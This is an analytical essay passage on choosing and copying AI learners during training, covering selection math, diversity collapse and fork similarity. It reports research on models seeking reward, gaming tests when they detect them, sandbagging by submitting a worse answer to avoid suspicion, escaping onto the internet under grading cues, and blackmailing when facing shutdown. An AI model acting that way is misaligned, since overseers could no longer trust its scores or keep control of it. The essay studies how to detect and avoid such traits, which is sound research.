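A learner that doesn't know that a program marks its work won't try to tamper with that program, so its clean record is poor evidence of what it will do once it finds out. Copying learners at this stage can't select for the right disposition. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study of how dispositions spread during language model training, points out that reward can't make a trait more or less common if none of the learner's actions display it.

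Even when a learner does act on a disposition, an observer may mistake it for a different one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. An observer could not tell which of the two it had learned without moving the coin.

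Something similar can happen with values. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes an experiment by Chloe Li's team in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The team started with two identical language models. It trained one on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux, by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. It then trained both on the same statements of those preferences. Afterwards the first model took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. A test of their cheese preferences could not have told them apart, although a developer who knew which documents each was trained on might have guessed the difference.

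### An early and a late version of o3

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured how conduct changed within one upbringing. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI language model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The run trained the model for ability and included no safety training.

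The researchers wanted to know whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or what it believed would be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a faithful one behave alike, so the researchers had to change the model's beliefs about the grader to tell which it was.

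The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented articles, textbooks and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool on a coding task it could not finish without the tool. The table shows the share of promises broken, from about 300 trials in each condition.

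| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn reward. Yet when both versions believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke fewer promises, so a developer who tested honesty under those conditions would have rated it higher. If two learners in a group differed in the same way, copying the higher scorer would spread the one whose honesty depended more on expected reward.

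The early figures should be treated with some caution. Both sets of documents cut the early version's broken promises well below their previous rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made the model think about honesty in general. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern on a second test, in which the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

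The researchers also tested beliefs with no moral content, such as whether the grader prefers single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during the run relative to that of users or OpenAI's leadership, though more strongly in some tests than in others. The relative influence of users and leadership hardly changed.

To check the method, they trained three copies of a different model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. It needed the opposing preference to work. In early trials with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

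Other training runs may not have the same effect. In December 2026, vigji, a participant in an AI safety course, tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 is an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The effect didn't appear. One replication on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the details of training.

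The o3 experiment followed one lineage, so it shows how conduct changed with age but not whether the ranking of learners changes. A developer choosing among eight young learners cares mainly about their ranking, which could stay the same even if all eight became more reward-seeking. To test whether it does, researchers would need to train several learners from different seeds and measure each one at the same ages.

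### Sudden changes and repaired learners

Character can also change abruptly. *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, an essay about Anthropic's 2025 report *From shortcuts to sabotage*, quotes the report on the timing of one such change. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose. The model's misalignment scores rose sharply on every test at the exact point when it learned to reward hack, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in any other way.

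A developer who compared learners just before that point would have found nothing wrong with this one. Just afterwards, the trick that damaged its character would also have raised its score on the programming tasks, so a program that copied the highest scorers would have been more likely to copy it.

Cheating doesn't always spread to the rest of a learner's conduct. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice and praising Hitler. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Their "Hacker Opus" cheated eagerly on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape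 onto the internet, but the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

A learner caught cheating in an early test might therefore be on its way to general misconduct, or it might have a bad habit that appears only in exams. A learner that cheats only in exams will seem trustworthy if the developer tests it with ordinary conversations.

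Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, sometimes compare a model at different stages of training. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic also found that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions. It trained the model further and released a later version that it judged acceptable.

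If Anthropic had discarded that lineage because of the early report, it would have lost a model it later thought fit to release. Anthropic knew about the model's faults and worked to correct them, so the case supports repairing a promising learner with a known fault. It gives much less reason to expect that another badly behaved young learner will improve by itself.

### How copying changes a group's character

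Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to calculate how the average of a trait changes when some individuals leave more descendants than others. If the group stays the same size, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz).

Here z is a learner's value on the trait, w is the number of places that the learner and its forks fill afterwards, and Δz is the change in the trait between the parent and its continuation. The first term, the covariance between the trait and the number of places, is the effect of copying. It is positive when learners with more of the trait get more copies. The second term is the average effect of later training, weighted by each learner's number of continuations.

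Suppose four of the eight learners flatter the people who test them, and four don't. The two highest scorers are both flatterers and the two lowest are both candid. When the developer replaces the lowest two with forks of the highest two, the number of flatterers rises from four to six. The covariance between being a flatterer and the number of places a learner holds after the replacement is 0.25, which matches the rise from 50% to 75%. Flattery spread because it was correlated with the score, although nobody chose it.

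The toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows the same thing in reinforcement learning. Each action had a quality and a second trait, and reward depended only on quality. The second trait became more common during training when it was correlated with high quality, and rarer when it was correlated with poor quality. The Price equation reproduced the observed changes.

Which agents get selected also depends on what the scorer ignores. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the selection of AI agents by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. A human judge might reward finishing a task except when it means breaking a rule, but an automated scorer that checks only for completion will reward finishing every time. If a developer uses that score to choose which agents to copy, an agent that stops to avoid breaking a rule loses its place to one that breaks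 the rule and finishes.

Copying the highest scorers would cause a problem in Cannell's simulated worlds, even though his agents never receive the judges' scores as reward. A habit that happened to please the judges would spread whether or not the agents knew about the judging. A few rounds of copying among eight learners exert far less pressure than millions of rewards, but the pressure comes from the score that was supposed to be independent of training.

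### Varied training and general strategies

The toy experiment does not establish which traits tend to go along with reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

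Suppose a learner gets 1,000 rewards in training. If they all come from one kind of task, a habit that suits only that task could receive all 1,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit can receive only ten, but the strategy of working out what the grader wants could still receive all 1,000. Variety therefore gives this general strategy an advantage, even if it is rare at the start.

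*Physics of RL* explores this with an earlier mathematical model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking take over even if the learner is very unlikely to think about reward at the start. The boundary where this happens is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability takes about the same multiple of extra variety to offset.

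A rich and varied childhood probably makes a learner more capable, but if the theory is right, it also reinforces the general habit of working out what the judges will reward. Since that habit may be very rare at first, a test at the end of stage one could easily miss it. The theory fits the growth of reward-seeking during o3's training, though one run can't show that variety caused it.

Wanting to serve the user also works as a general strategy if graders consistently reward good service. Varied training doesn't in itself favour bad character, but it can't separate the two motives unless some tasks reward them differently.

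### Early habits that persist

There is also reason to expect early conduct to last. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies behaviour that the reward ignores, such as whether a model feels happy or distressed while it completes a coding task. In these models, whichever way of succeeding is more common at the start can become even more common during training, because the learner gets more practice at it.

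We can calculate the answer for the simplest form of reinforcement learning. Suppose a young learner succeeds honestly in 20% of attempts, succeeds by flattery in 10% and fails in 70%, and both kinds of success earn the same reward. By the time it succeeds in 98% of attempts, it does so honestly in 90% and by flattery in 8%, so the ratio of honest success to flattery has risen from 2 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

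| Stage of training | Honest success | Success by flattery | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Partway | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| Late | 90% | 8% | 2% |

A second learner that began with the two percentages reversed would end up flattering in 90% of attempts. An early test would predict both outcomes very well, and copying the first learner would be a good choice. The calculation depends on flattery being rewarded exactly as much as the alternative. If flattery were rewarded even slightly more, continued training could eventually reverse the first learner's preference.

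Developers can also establish good habits deliberately. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, trained a model using reinforcement learning, with a small share of the training devoted to realistic scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests of things like honesty, flattery and reward hacking. Training on health scenarios alone also improved conduct outside health. Hostile prompts had much less effect on the model than on the baseline, and harmful training eroded its good traits less.

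Li's team found that models behaved much better if they read documents explaining their intended values before their training in conduct. The team tested them in situations where an agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could respond with blackmail or espionage. The documents cut the average rate of harmful behaviour from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The team did not test whether this advantage would survive reinforcement learning.

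Both experiments suggest that good character can spread and resist some pressure. But they compare different upbringings, so they are better evidence about how to raise a learner than about which of eight similarly raised learners to copy. Resisting a burst of harmful training is also easier than staying honest through twenty subjective years in which dishonesty sometimes brings rewards.

### Children and young champions

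Because Cannell's proposal borrows from childhood, studies of people give a rough idea of how early character settles. Psychologists measure rank-order stability, the correlation between people's positions on a trait at two ages. *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 long-term studies. Over about seven years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70.

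If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that a child in the top half on some trait has about a 60% chance of still being there seven years later. With a correlation of 0.74, the chance is 77%. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, analysed a larger and newer set of studies. They also found that stability rose in early life, but it levelled off in young adulthood instead of continuing to climb into middle age.

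In the four-stage model, copying does as well as raising each learner separately when scores after stage one correlate at only about 0.17 with final scores. The childhood correlation of 0.31 is higher, so a weak early signal of character could still raise the average of a group. But correlations fall as the interval grows, and seven years is only part of a thirty-year upbringing. A developer may also care less about the average than about avoiding one treacherous adult, and a correlation of 0.31 gives little protection against that.

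Research on early talent concerns ability rather than conduct, but it shows how much the top group can change by adulthood. *Recent Discoveries on the Acquisition of the Highest Levels of Human Performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. About nine in ten of the top young performers and the top adult performers were different people. The best young performers had usually specialised early and improved quickly, while the best adults had more often practised several disciplines and improved gradually at first.

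An overlap of one in ten is far more than chance would produce, because only a tiny fraction of children who take up chess reach the world's top ten. Early success raises the odds of later success, but a selector choosing at that age would still miss most of the future champions. Choosing two learners from eight is a much less extreme selection, so it should miss a smaller share of those who would turn out best.

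AI learners differ from people in several ways that weaken the comparison. Children differ in their genes, which probably explains some of the stability in their personalities, whereas learners of one design share the same built-in drives and differ only through experience and chance. The learners' ranking by character might therefore change more easily. Young athletes can get injured or lose interest, which has no close counterpart in a learner that the developer keeps training. A developer can rewrite a learner's reward system partway through its upbringing, but a school can't do that to a 12-year-old. People in personality studies had little to gain from seeming kind, while a learner that understands the copying rule might gain a great deal from seeming so.

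### The cost of each mistake

Suppose that, of 800 learners, 600 would become trustworthy adults and 200 would not. An early test that passes 90% of the first group and 60% of the second would wrongly fail 60 learners and wrongly pass 120.

| Adult character | Pass the early test | Fail the early test |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 540 | 60 |
| Untrustworthy | 120 | 80 |

Of the 660 that pass, 18% will turn out badly, and 43% of the 140 that fail would have turned out well. The test is informative, since a quarter of all the learners would turn out badly, but a developer who acts on it will often make both mistakes.

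A developer who stops a good learner loses one candidate. The developer can undo the mistake by resuming from the checkpoint, but will only do so if something later gives them a reason to look again. The learners lost this way tend to be late developers, the kind Cannell had in mind when he warned against culling selfish children.

Copying a bad learner does more damage, because its forks all start with the same fault. If the developer filled all eight places with forks of one learner that had passed, there would be an 18% chance that this learner was bad. In that case, later training might correct some of the forks, but the developer could not count on any of them being free of the fault. Eight unrelated learners would almost certainly include at least one trustworthy one, though the developer would still have to recognise it.

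### More tests and a look inside

More tests can help a good deal if their errors are independent. In the example, if each learner took four such tests, only 6% of those that passed all four would be untrustworthy. But suppose the 120 untrustworthy learners passed because they recognised the test. They would recognise and pass the next three too, while some trustworthy learners would fail one by accident. Then 23% of the learners with perfect records would be untrustworthy, up from 18% after a single test.

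OpenAI uses the term "alignment evaluation awareness" for the second case, in which a model acts more aligned because it knows its alignment is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models gaming even tests for reward-seeking. One model wrote that it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, treated the contrast between a grader and a user as a test and submitted the code the user preferred. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such gaming can happen, but not how often.

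A developer can also read a model's written reasoning, which has revealed behavior that a score would hide. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But written reasoning is an incomplete guide. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 each wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of their transcripts, although the experiment with invented documents found a large difference between them.

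Inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal some of what it doesn't write down. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that internal patterns differed between tasks that were easier to cheat on and tasks that were harder, and that the difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned.

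These results make inspection more credible, but if a pattern grows during training, there may be little of it to find in a young learner. A loyal learner may also understand how its work is scored, so finding that knowledge doesn't show that a learner wants to please the grader. If the developer copies only the learners that pass inspection, then by the Price equation any trait that helps a learner pass will spread, including bad motives in a form the monitor can't detect.

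Checkpoints allow a better test, which a parent could never use. A developer can copy a learner, change the copy's beliefs about who is watching or what earns reward, observe its behavior, and then discard it. The original never experiences the test, so it can't learn from it. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 this way, using roughly 20 million words and word fragments of invented text for each pair of opposing preferences about coding style. Language models easily take in beliefs from documents, but it is unknown whether a brain-like learner would. Its developer might need another way to change its beliefs.

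Outside researchers have begun to get this kind of access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining training checkpoints, training data and records of changes to the training to judge whether it gave the models an incentive to work against their developers. Goodfire will monitor training runs by analysing the models' internal activity.

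## What happens to diversity when the winners are copied?

A fault in one learner matters more when other learners descend from it, and repeated copying can make every learner a descendant of the same one. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two populations, one that learned to generate images and one that learned to play Atari games, and in both, every learner came to descend from a single one. Other large branches lasted for much of the training before they died out. Jaderberg and colleagues take these branches as a sign that the method explored several promising solutions before converging on one.

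We call a starting learner a founder as long as some current learner descends from it. In an exploit step, a learner discards everything it had and copies one parent. This can end a founder's line but can't start a new one, so the number of founders never rises. We still need to work out how quickly it falls.

### How chance alone leaves one ancestor

Suppose all the learners are equally good, so each replacement stops a random learner and copies another random one. Population geneticists call this the Moran model and use it to study how family lines die out by chance.

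We can find the time to a single founder by tracing the final learners' ancestry backwards, one replacement at a time. Suppose the ancestry has narrowed to k learners out of N. The replacement before that joins two of the k lines only if one of them was the new copy and another was its parent. The chance of this is k(k − 1)/[N(N − 1)], so going from k lines to k − 1 takes N(N − 1)/[k(k − 1)] replacements on average. Adding up these waits from k = N down to k = 2 gives

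N(N − 1) × (1 − 1/N) = (N − 1)².

Eight learners all descend from a single founder after about 49 random replacements. For forty learners the number is 1,521, or about 190 rounds if eight learners copy in each round. More than half of the replacements happen when only two founders are left. With eight learners, that last step takes 28 of the 49.

In the 2017 trees, the image-generating population had 45 learners, and each went through about 200 comparisons. If the bottom fifth copied every time, that makes about 1,800 replacements. Random copying among 45 learners takes 1,936 replacements on average before all of them descend from one founder, and has roughly an even chance of getting there within 1,800. The single ancestor is therefore weak evidence that the winning line was better than the others. Random copying also produces long-lived branches, so those are weak evidence of useful exploration.

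The eight-place example has only three comparisons and six replacements. If the replacements were random, about four of the eight founders would still have descendants at the end. Chance alone therefore poses little danger to diversity in a short upbringing with few comparisons.

### How selection speeds this up

In practice, copying favours some learners, so their lines spread faster than they would by chance. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, measured this difference in populations of twenty AI agents over 25 rounds of arithmetic problems. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Agents earned money for answering. One market fined them for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token (a word or piece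 of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced it. In a third condition, copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two other randomly chosen agents each round.

| Condition | Replacements per run | Founders left | Share of the largest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 50 | 6.7 | 32% |
| Charge per token | about 50 | 1.3 | 93% |
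| Fine for wrong answers | 18 or 19 | 5.1 | 47% |

The table gives averages over ten runs. The Moran model predicts that about six founders will remain after 50 random replacements, which is close to what the researchers found, and that it will take 361 replacements to leave only one. The market that charged for tokens got down to one founder in eight of its ten runs, with about 50 replacements. The other market made far fewer replacements. Random copying at the same rate would have left ten or eleven founders, twice as many as that market had.

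These agents inherited instructions, and a fork inherits weights, but the arithmetic of descent is the same for both.

The language-model experiment by Xu and colleagues is harder to interpret. Its eight learners made 82 replacements on the Enigmata puzzles. With that many random replacements, all eight would descend from one founder nearly nine times in ten. But a learner could also copy an old checkpoint, including one of its own or one from a line that had died out, so some replacements didn't spread any line and a lost line could return. A run with sixteen learners made 180 replacements, fewer than the 225 that random copying needs on average to leave a single line. All the learners began as copies of one finished model, so if one line did take over, the population lost only what the other lines had learned since the split.

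Xu's population did keep some variety in its settings. The learners could use either of two reinforcement learning methods, and both were still in use late in the run. Random changes to settings keep producing this variety, so a developer can't conclude from a wide range of learning rates that the learners come from different founders.

### What the population loses

Forks of one parent start from the same solution and may all get stuck there. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated population of 60 agents, each a set of twelve genes, on a landscape of scores with many separate peaks. With selection that preserved diversity, the population came close to the highest peak within 80 generations. Without it, the population settled on a lower peak early. The genes stand in for skills, and the simulation doesn't train any neural networks.

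The lines that copying eliminates may also have been the more promising ones. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a method of improving coding agents that uses evidence from the whole population to diagnose an agent's mistakes. In its three runs, the best agents came from parents that had solved 42, 37 and 41 tasks, each fewer than the median agent at the time. A rule that copied only the top scorers would have passed over all three parents.

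But the same runs are also evidence against valuing diversity too highly. The successful lineage had appeared by the second generation, and the method kept returning to it. The method had a good diagnosis of each agent's faults, and the paper concludes that it needed neither a diverse population nor a member with a rare skill. A developer who can find and repair faults has less need for alternative lineages than one who can only choose among them.

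Having other lineages to choose from matters most when a fault is discovered late. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. By the end, every agent usually had the same ancestor, so there was no separate, more careful lineage to choose instead.

### Two kinds of collapse

Copying can also fail through hyperparameter collapse, which has little to do with ancestry. Learners with low learning rates keep winning early comparisons until no learner in the population can learn much. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* distinguishes this from diversity collapse, in which the population stops improving because the learners have become too alike to find anything new, whatever their settings.

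The paper's Humanoid robot can earn a fair reward by running on one leg, and any change to that gait lowers the reward before it brings a benefit. In one run with ordinary copying, the learning rate fell and the population stopped improving after 340 million steps, while other methods were still improving at a billion.

To isolate diversity collapse, the researchers gave all 32 learners the same standard settings, kept those settings fixed, and let the learners copy only weights. They compared these learners with 32 others trained separately with the same settings, and repeated everything seven times. Copying still did worse than separate training in some cases, and changes in settings can't have been the cause because the settings were fixed.

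On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying with fixed settings beat separate training, but copying did worse when the settings could also change. The settings are therefore mainly responsible for ordinary copying gaining almost nothing in its last 950 million steps on the Walker2D robot.

The Moran calculation suggests why frequent copying reduces diversity so quickly. These populations replaced eight of their 32 learners at each comparison. With a comparison every million steps, random replacement alone would leave one founder after about 120 million steps, an eighth of the way through the longer runs. If comparisons were 50 million steps apart, about six founders would be left at the end of those runs. Selection would lower both figures.

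A developer needs to know which collapse is happening, because the remedies differ. Training the forks briefly at one low learning rate before comparing them helps against hyperparameter collapse, but it doesn't make a population of near-duplicates more diverse. If every learner in the eight-place example keeps the same settings throughout, only diversity collapse is possible.

### Waiting, and ignoring small differences

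The simplest remedy is a burn-in, an initial period without copying. DeepMind used one with IMPALA, a system for training game-playing agents on many computers at once. Its population of 24 learners played for 20 million frames before any could copy another, because very rapid adaptation at the start reduces diversity. In the eight-place example, skipping the first comparison would cut the replacements from six to four, and random copying would then leave about five founders instead of four.

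A burn-in, which delays the first round of copying, only postpones the loss of diversity. It may help more by giving the developer better evidence of which learners are promising.

IMPALA's learners also copied only when the other learner's score was more than five percentage points higher. A threshold like this directly counters the random replacement in the Moran model. When learners are nearly tied, their ranking is mostly luck, and replacing one with another removes a line for no good reason, so the threshold keeps both. It doesn't help when one line is far ahead on the early score, which is the dangerous case if that score is misleading.

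Xu and colleagues adopted thresholds because they thought that replacing weights too often reduces diversity. They also required each learner to run for at least 30 minutes before its first decision, and for at least 40 more after a copy or a change of settings, so that the effect could show. Thresholds and pauses slow the loss, but over a long upbringing the total can still pass 49, as it did there. The gains over separate training came from the whole method, so we can't tell how much the thresholds and pauses contributed.

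### Groups that compare at different intervals

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* divides its 32 learners into four groups of eight. One group compares its members every million steps, and the other three do so every 10, 25 and 50 million steps. The fast group finds quick improvements, while the slower groups give learners more time to develop before they are compared.

At each comparison in a group, the top four learners carry on and the bottom two copy the top two. The remaining two places are open to migrants. If a learner from another group scores higher than the one in that place, it moves in as a copy. What it brings depends on where it comes from:

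- A learner from a slower group brings both its weights and its settings. If it is ahead despite fewer comparisons, the fast group has probably got stuck.
- A learner from a faster group brings only its weights. It takes its settings from the best learner in its new group, so a learning rate that has fallen too far can't spread.

After a billion steps, this method's best learner was ahead of the best separate learner on all five robots, by 34% on Humanoid, 36% on Walker2D and between 6% and 13% on the other three. It was also ahead at 50 million steps, so the method's focus on long-term results didn't slow its early progress.

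Two further experiments changed the migration rule, and both produced worse results. In one, migrants always brought their settings. In the other, the researchers stopped migration and ran four isolated groups. Only the isolated groups were certain to keep at least four founders. So for producing one strong learner, keeping lines apart for a while and letting the best spread later worked better than preserving them all to the end. A developer who also wants protection against a hidden fault might still prefer the isolated groups.

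Chebykin and colleagues consider eight learners too few to divide into groups by interval. Groups of two are too small to include all four of winners, survivors, migrants and losers.

### Rewarding difference

A developer can also keep some learners because they are unusual. Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) did this with networks that classify images in *Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training*. They normally carried the 20 most accurate of their 40 networks into the next generation. In some generations, they instead took the 30 most accurate and kept the 20 of those that differed most from one another. They measured difference by which of 400 randomly chosen validation images each network got right, so two equally accurate networks counted as different if they made different mistakes. They switched this rule on and off every five generations to alternate between exploring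 and pursuing the best score.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the method reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for ordinary population-based training. A single network with a hand-made schedule of learning rates reached 92.4% and used a fortieth of the computing. Liang and colleagues also changed several other things, including the formula that measures a network's errors during training, and they leave measuring each part's contribution to future work. The experiment therefore supports the combination but provides little evidence about the effect of novelty.

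A more basic difficulty with using novelty to protect character is that the program can only reward differences it can measure. Two learners that behave alike for different reasons would count as duplicates, though keeping both might matter a great deal. Learners copied from the same founder can also make quite different mistakes while sharing an inherited fault.

### Resets and newcomers

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, in a league of agents, some of them trained to find weaknesses in the others. The team periodically reset some of these specialists to an earlier checkpoint, a network that had learned by imitating human players. A specialist that had perfected one attack could then start over and develop another.

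Resetting learners to an earlier checkpoint restores variety in what they do, but all the reset learners share the same ancestor. Resets help when learners have developed rigid habits since the checkpoint, but they can't remove a fault that was already there. They also suit opponents better than candidates for the final choice, because a reset learner has to make up the lost training.

A new founder would bring in variety that a reset can't, but it starts with less training than its rivals. *Athanor* (2026) describes four AI agents that worked together to improve a language model. By the fourth day, all four were refining one model and merging each other's versions of it. They tried to diversify by training a new lineage from the base model on other data. It stayed near a score of 55 when the team's best was near 62, and merging it into the main line lowered the score on logic problems, so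 one of the agents dropped it. A second alternative lineage was also dropped.

Perhaps neither newcomer had special promise, but comparing current scores couldn't have shown it if they had, because the main line had a long head start. Newcomers need time before they are compared with older learners. Chebykin and colleagues' method partly provides this by giving some learners new random weights and then waiting longer before the next comparison.

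### Four families in eight places

A developer with only eight places can still protect several founders. The developer starts eight learners, compares them after stage one, then keeps the best four and forks each once, making four families of two. After stages two and three, the developer compares learners only within their own family and replaces the weaker with a fork of the stronger. At the end, the developer tests all eight adults and keeps the best.

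This design uses the same thirty-two stages of training as the others and guarantees that four founders survive. We can compare the results using the stage model, in which σ is the spread of separately raised adults and r is the correlation between an early signal and a stage's lasting contribution. The table assumes an accurate test of the adults at the end. "Full copying" fills all eight places with forks of the best learner after each of the first three stages.

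| Design | Founders at the end | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 0 | Gain if r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copying | 1 | 2.85σ | 0.71σ | 0.28σ |
| Four families | 4 | 2.0σ | 1.3σ | 1.1σ |
| Separate upbringings | 8 | 1.42σ | 1.42σ | 1.42σ |

When the early signal is perfect, the four families do about 0.8σ worse than full copying. When it is useless, they do only slightly worse than separate upbringings. A mildly misleading signal lowers their result by about 0.3σ, compared with more than 1.1σ for full copying. In this model, the four families are the best of the three designs when r is between roughly 0.17 and 0.43. A developer who has never raised such a learner before may well be in that range, or at least cannot rule it out.

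The families also limit the damage from a hidden fault. In the earlier example, a single surviving founder that had passed a test of character had an 18% chance of being bad. With four founders, the chance that all of them are bad is about one in a thousand if their faults are independent. The faults probably aren't independent, since the founders had the same kind of upbringing and passed the same test, so the risk is somewhere between the two figures.

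Besides lowering the gain, protection lets a family that is plainly failing keep its two places, which use a quarter of the computing, until the end. The developer could allow one exception and give those places to another family if the gap is very large, but this would eliminate one founder's family. The design also needs as many tests as copying does. Starting with four founders instead of eight would save four of the thirty-two stages but would lower the gain with a perfect signal to about 1.7σ.

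If the developer later wants back one of the four learners dropped after stage one, it would have to train that learner from its checkpoint for three more stages, which is almost a tenth of the original training.

All these figures assume that two forks of one parent drift apart during a stage as much as two unrelated learners would. At the opposite extreme, forks stay identical. With a perfect signal, full copying would then gain only 0.7σ, and the four families would gain 1.3σ because they would still contain four different upbringings.

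## How alike are forks, and how different are learners raised separately?

Two forks of one parent are similar but not identical, and how much they diverge depends heavily on when the developer copies the parent.

### When the outcome settles

A network with only two weights shows why timing matters. It multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and it should learn to return the input unchanged, so any pair with *ab* = 1 is perfect. Training takes the weights to (1, 1) if both start at 0.01, but to (−1, −1) if both start at −0.01. Lowering each weight by 0.02 at the start can thus change which solution the network reaches. Once both weights have grown to 0.5, the network reaches (1, 1) with or without that change.

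The midpoint between two solutions shows whether they are of the same kind. The midpoint of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), a network that returns zero for every input. But the midpoint of (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25) is a network whose output is only 5% too large.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied this test to networks that classify images. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with the images in different random orders and under different random distortions. They measured the error of 30 networks spaced evenly along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two trained copies. If the barrier was below two percentage points, they counted the copies as reaching the same region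 of solutions.

| Network | Images | Copies reach the same region if they split after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When copies of the four larger networks split at the very start, the networks in the middle of the line between them did no better than guessing. The times in the table are for new images. On the training images, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle at any point the researchers tried.

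Late forks have less time to separate, which might have explained the whole result. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every pair of copies a full-length course of training after the split. The barriers hardly changed, so the copies stayed together because of the parent's state rather than a shortage of time. In the eight-place example, the first comparison comes a quarter of the way through the upbringing, later than any time in the table. Nobody knows whether a brain-like learner would settle on the same schedule, but if it did, all the forks in that example would stay in their parents' regions.

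In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-20 for 200 passes through the data and found that training settled the final region within the first two or three passes. Forks that split later agreed more often on test images, but even forks in the same region gave different answers on a noticeable share of them.

A second experiment in the same paper helps show how much a late fork can still learn. At various points in training, Fort and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation of itself, in which each weight has a fixed effect on the output for any given image. Further training could then only recombine features the network could already detect. From somewhere between 15% and 45% of the way through, this restricted training worked about as well as ordinary training, because the network already had most of the features it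 needed. A fork made after that point can use its features differently, but it may need few new ones if it trains on the same task.

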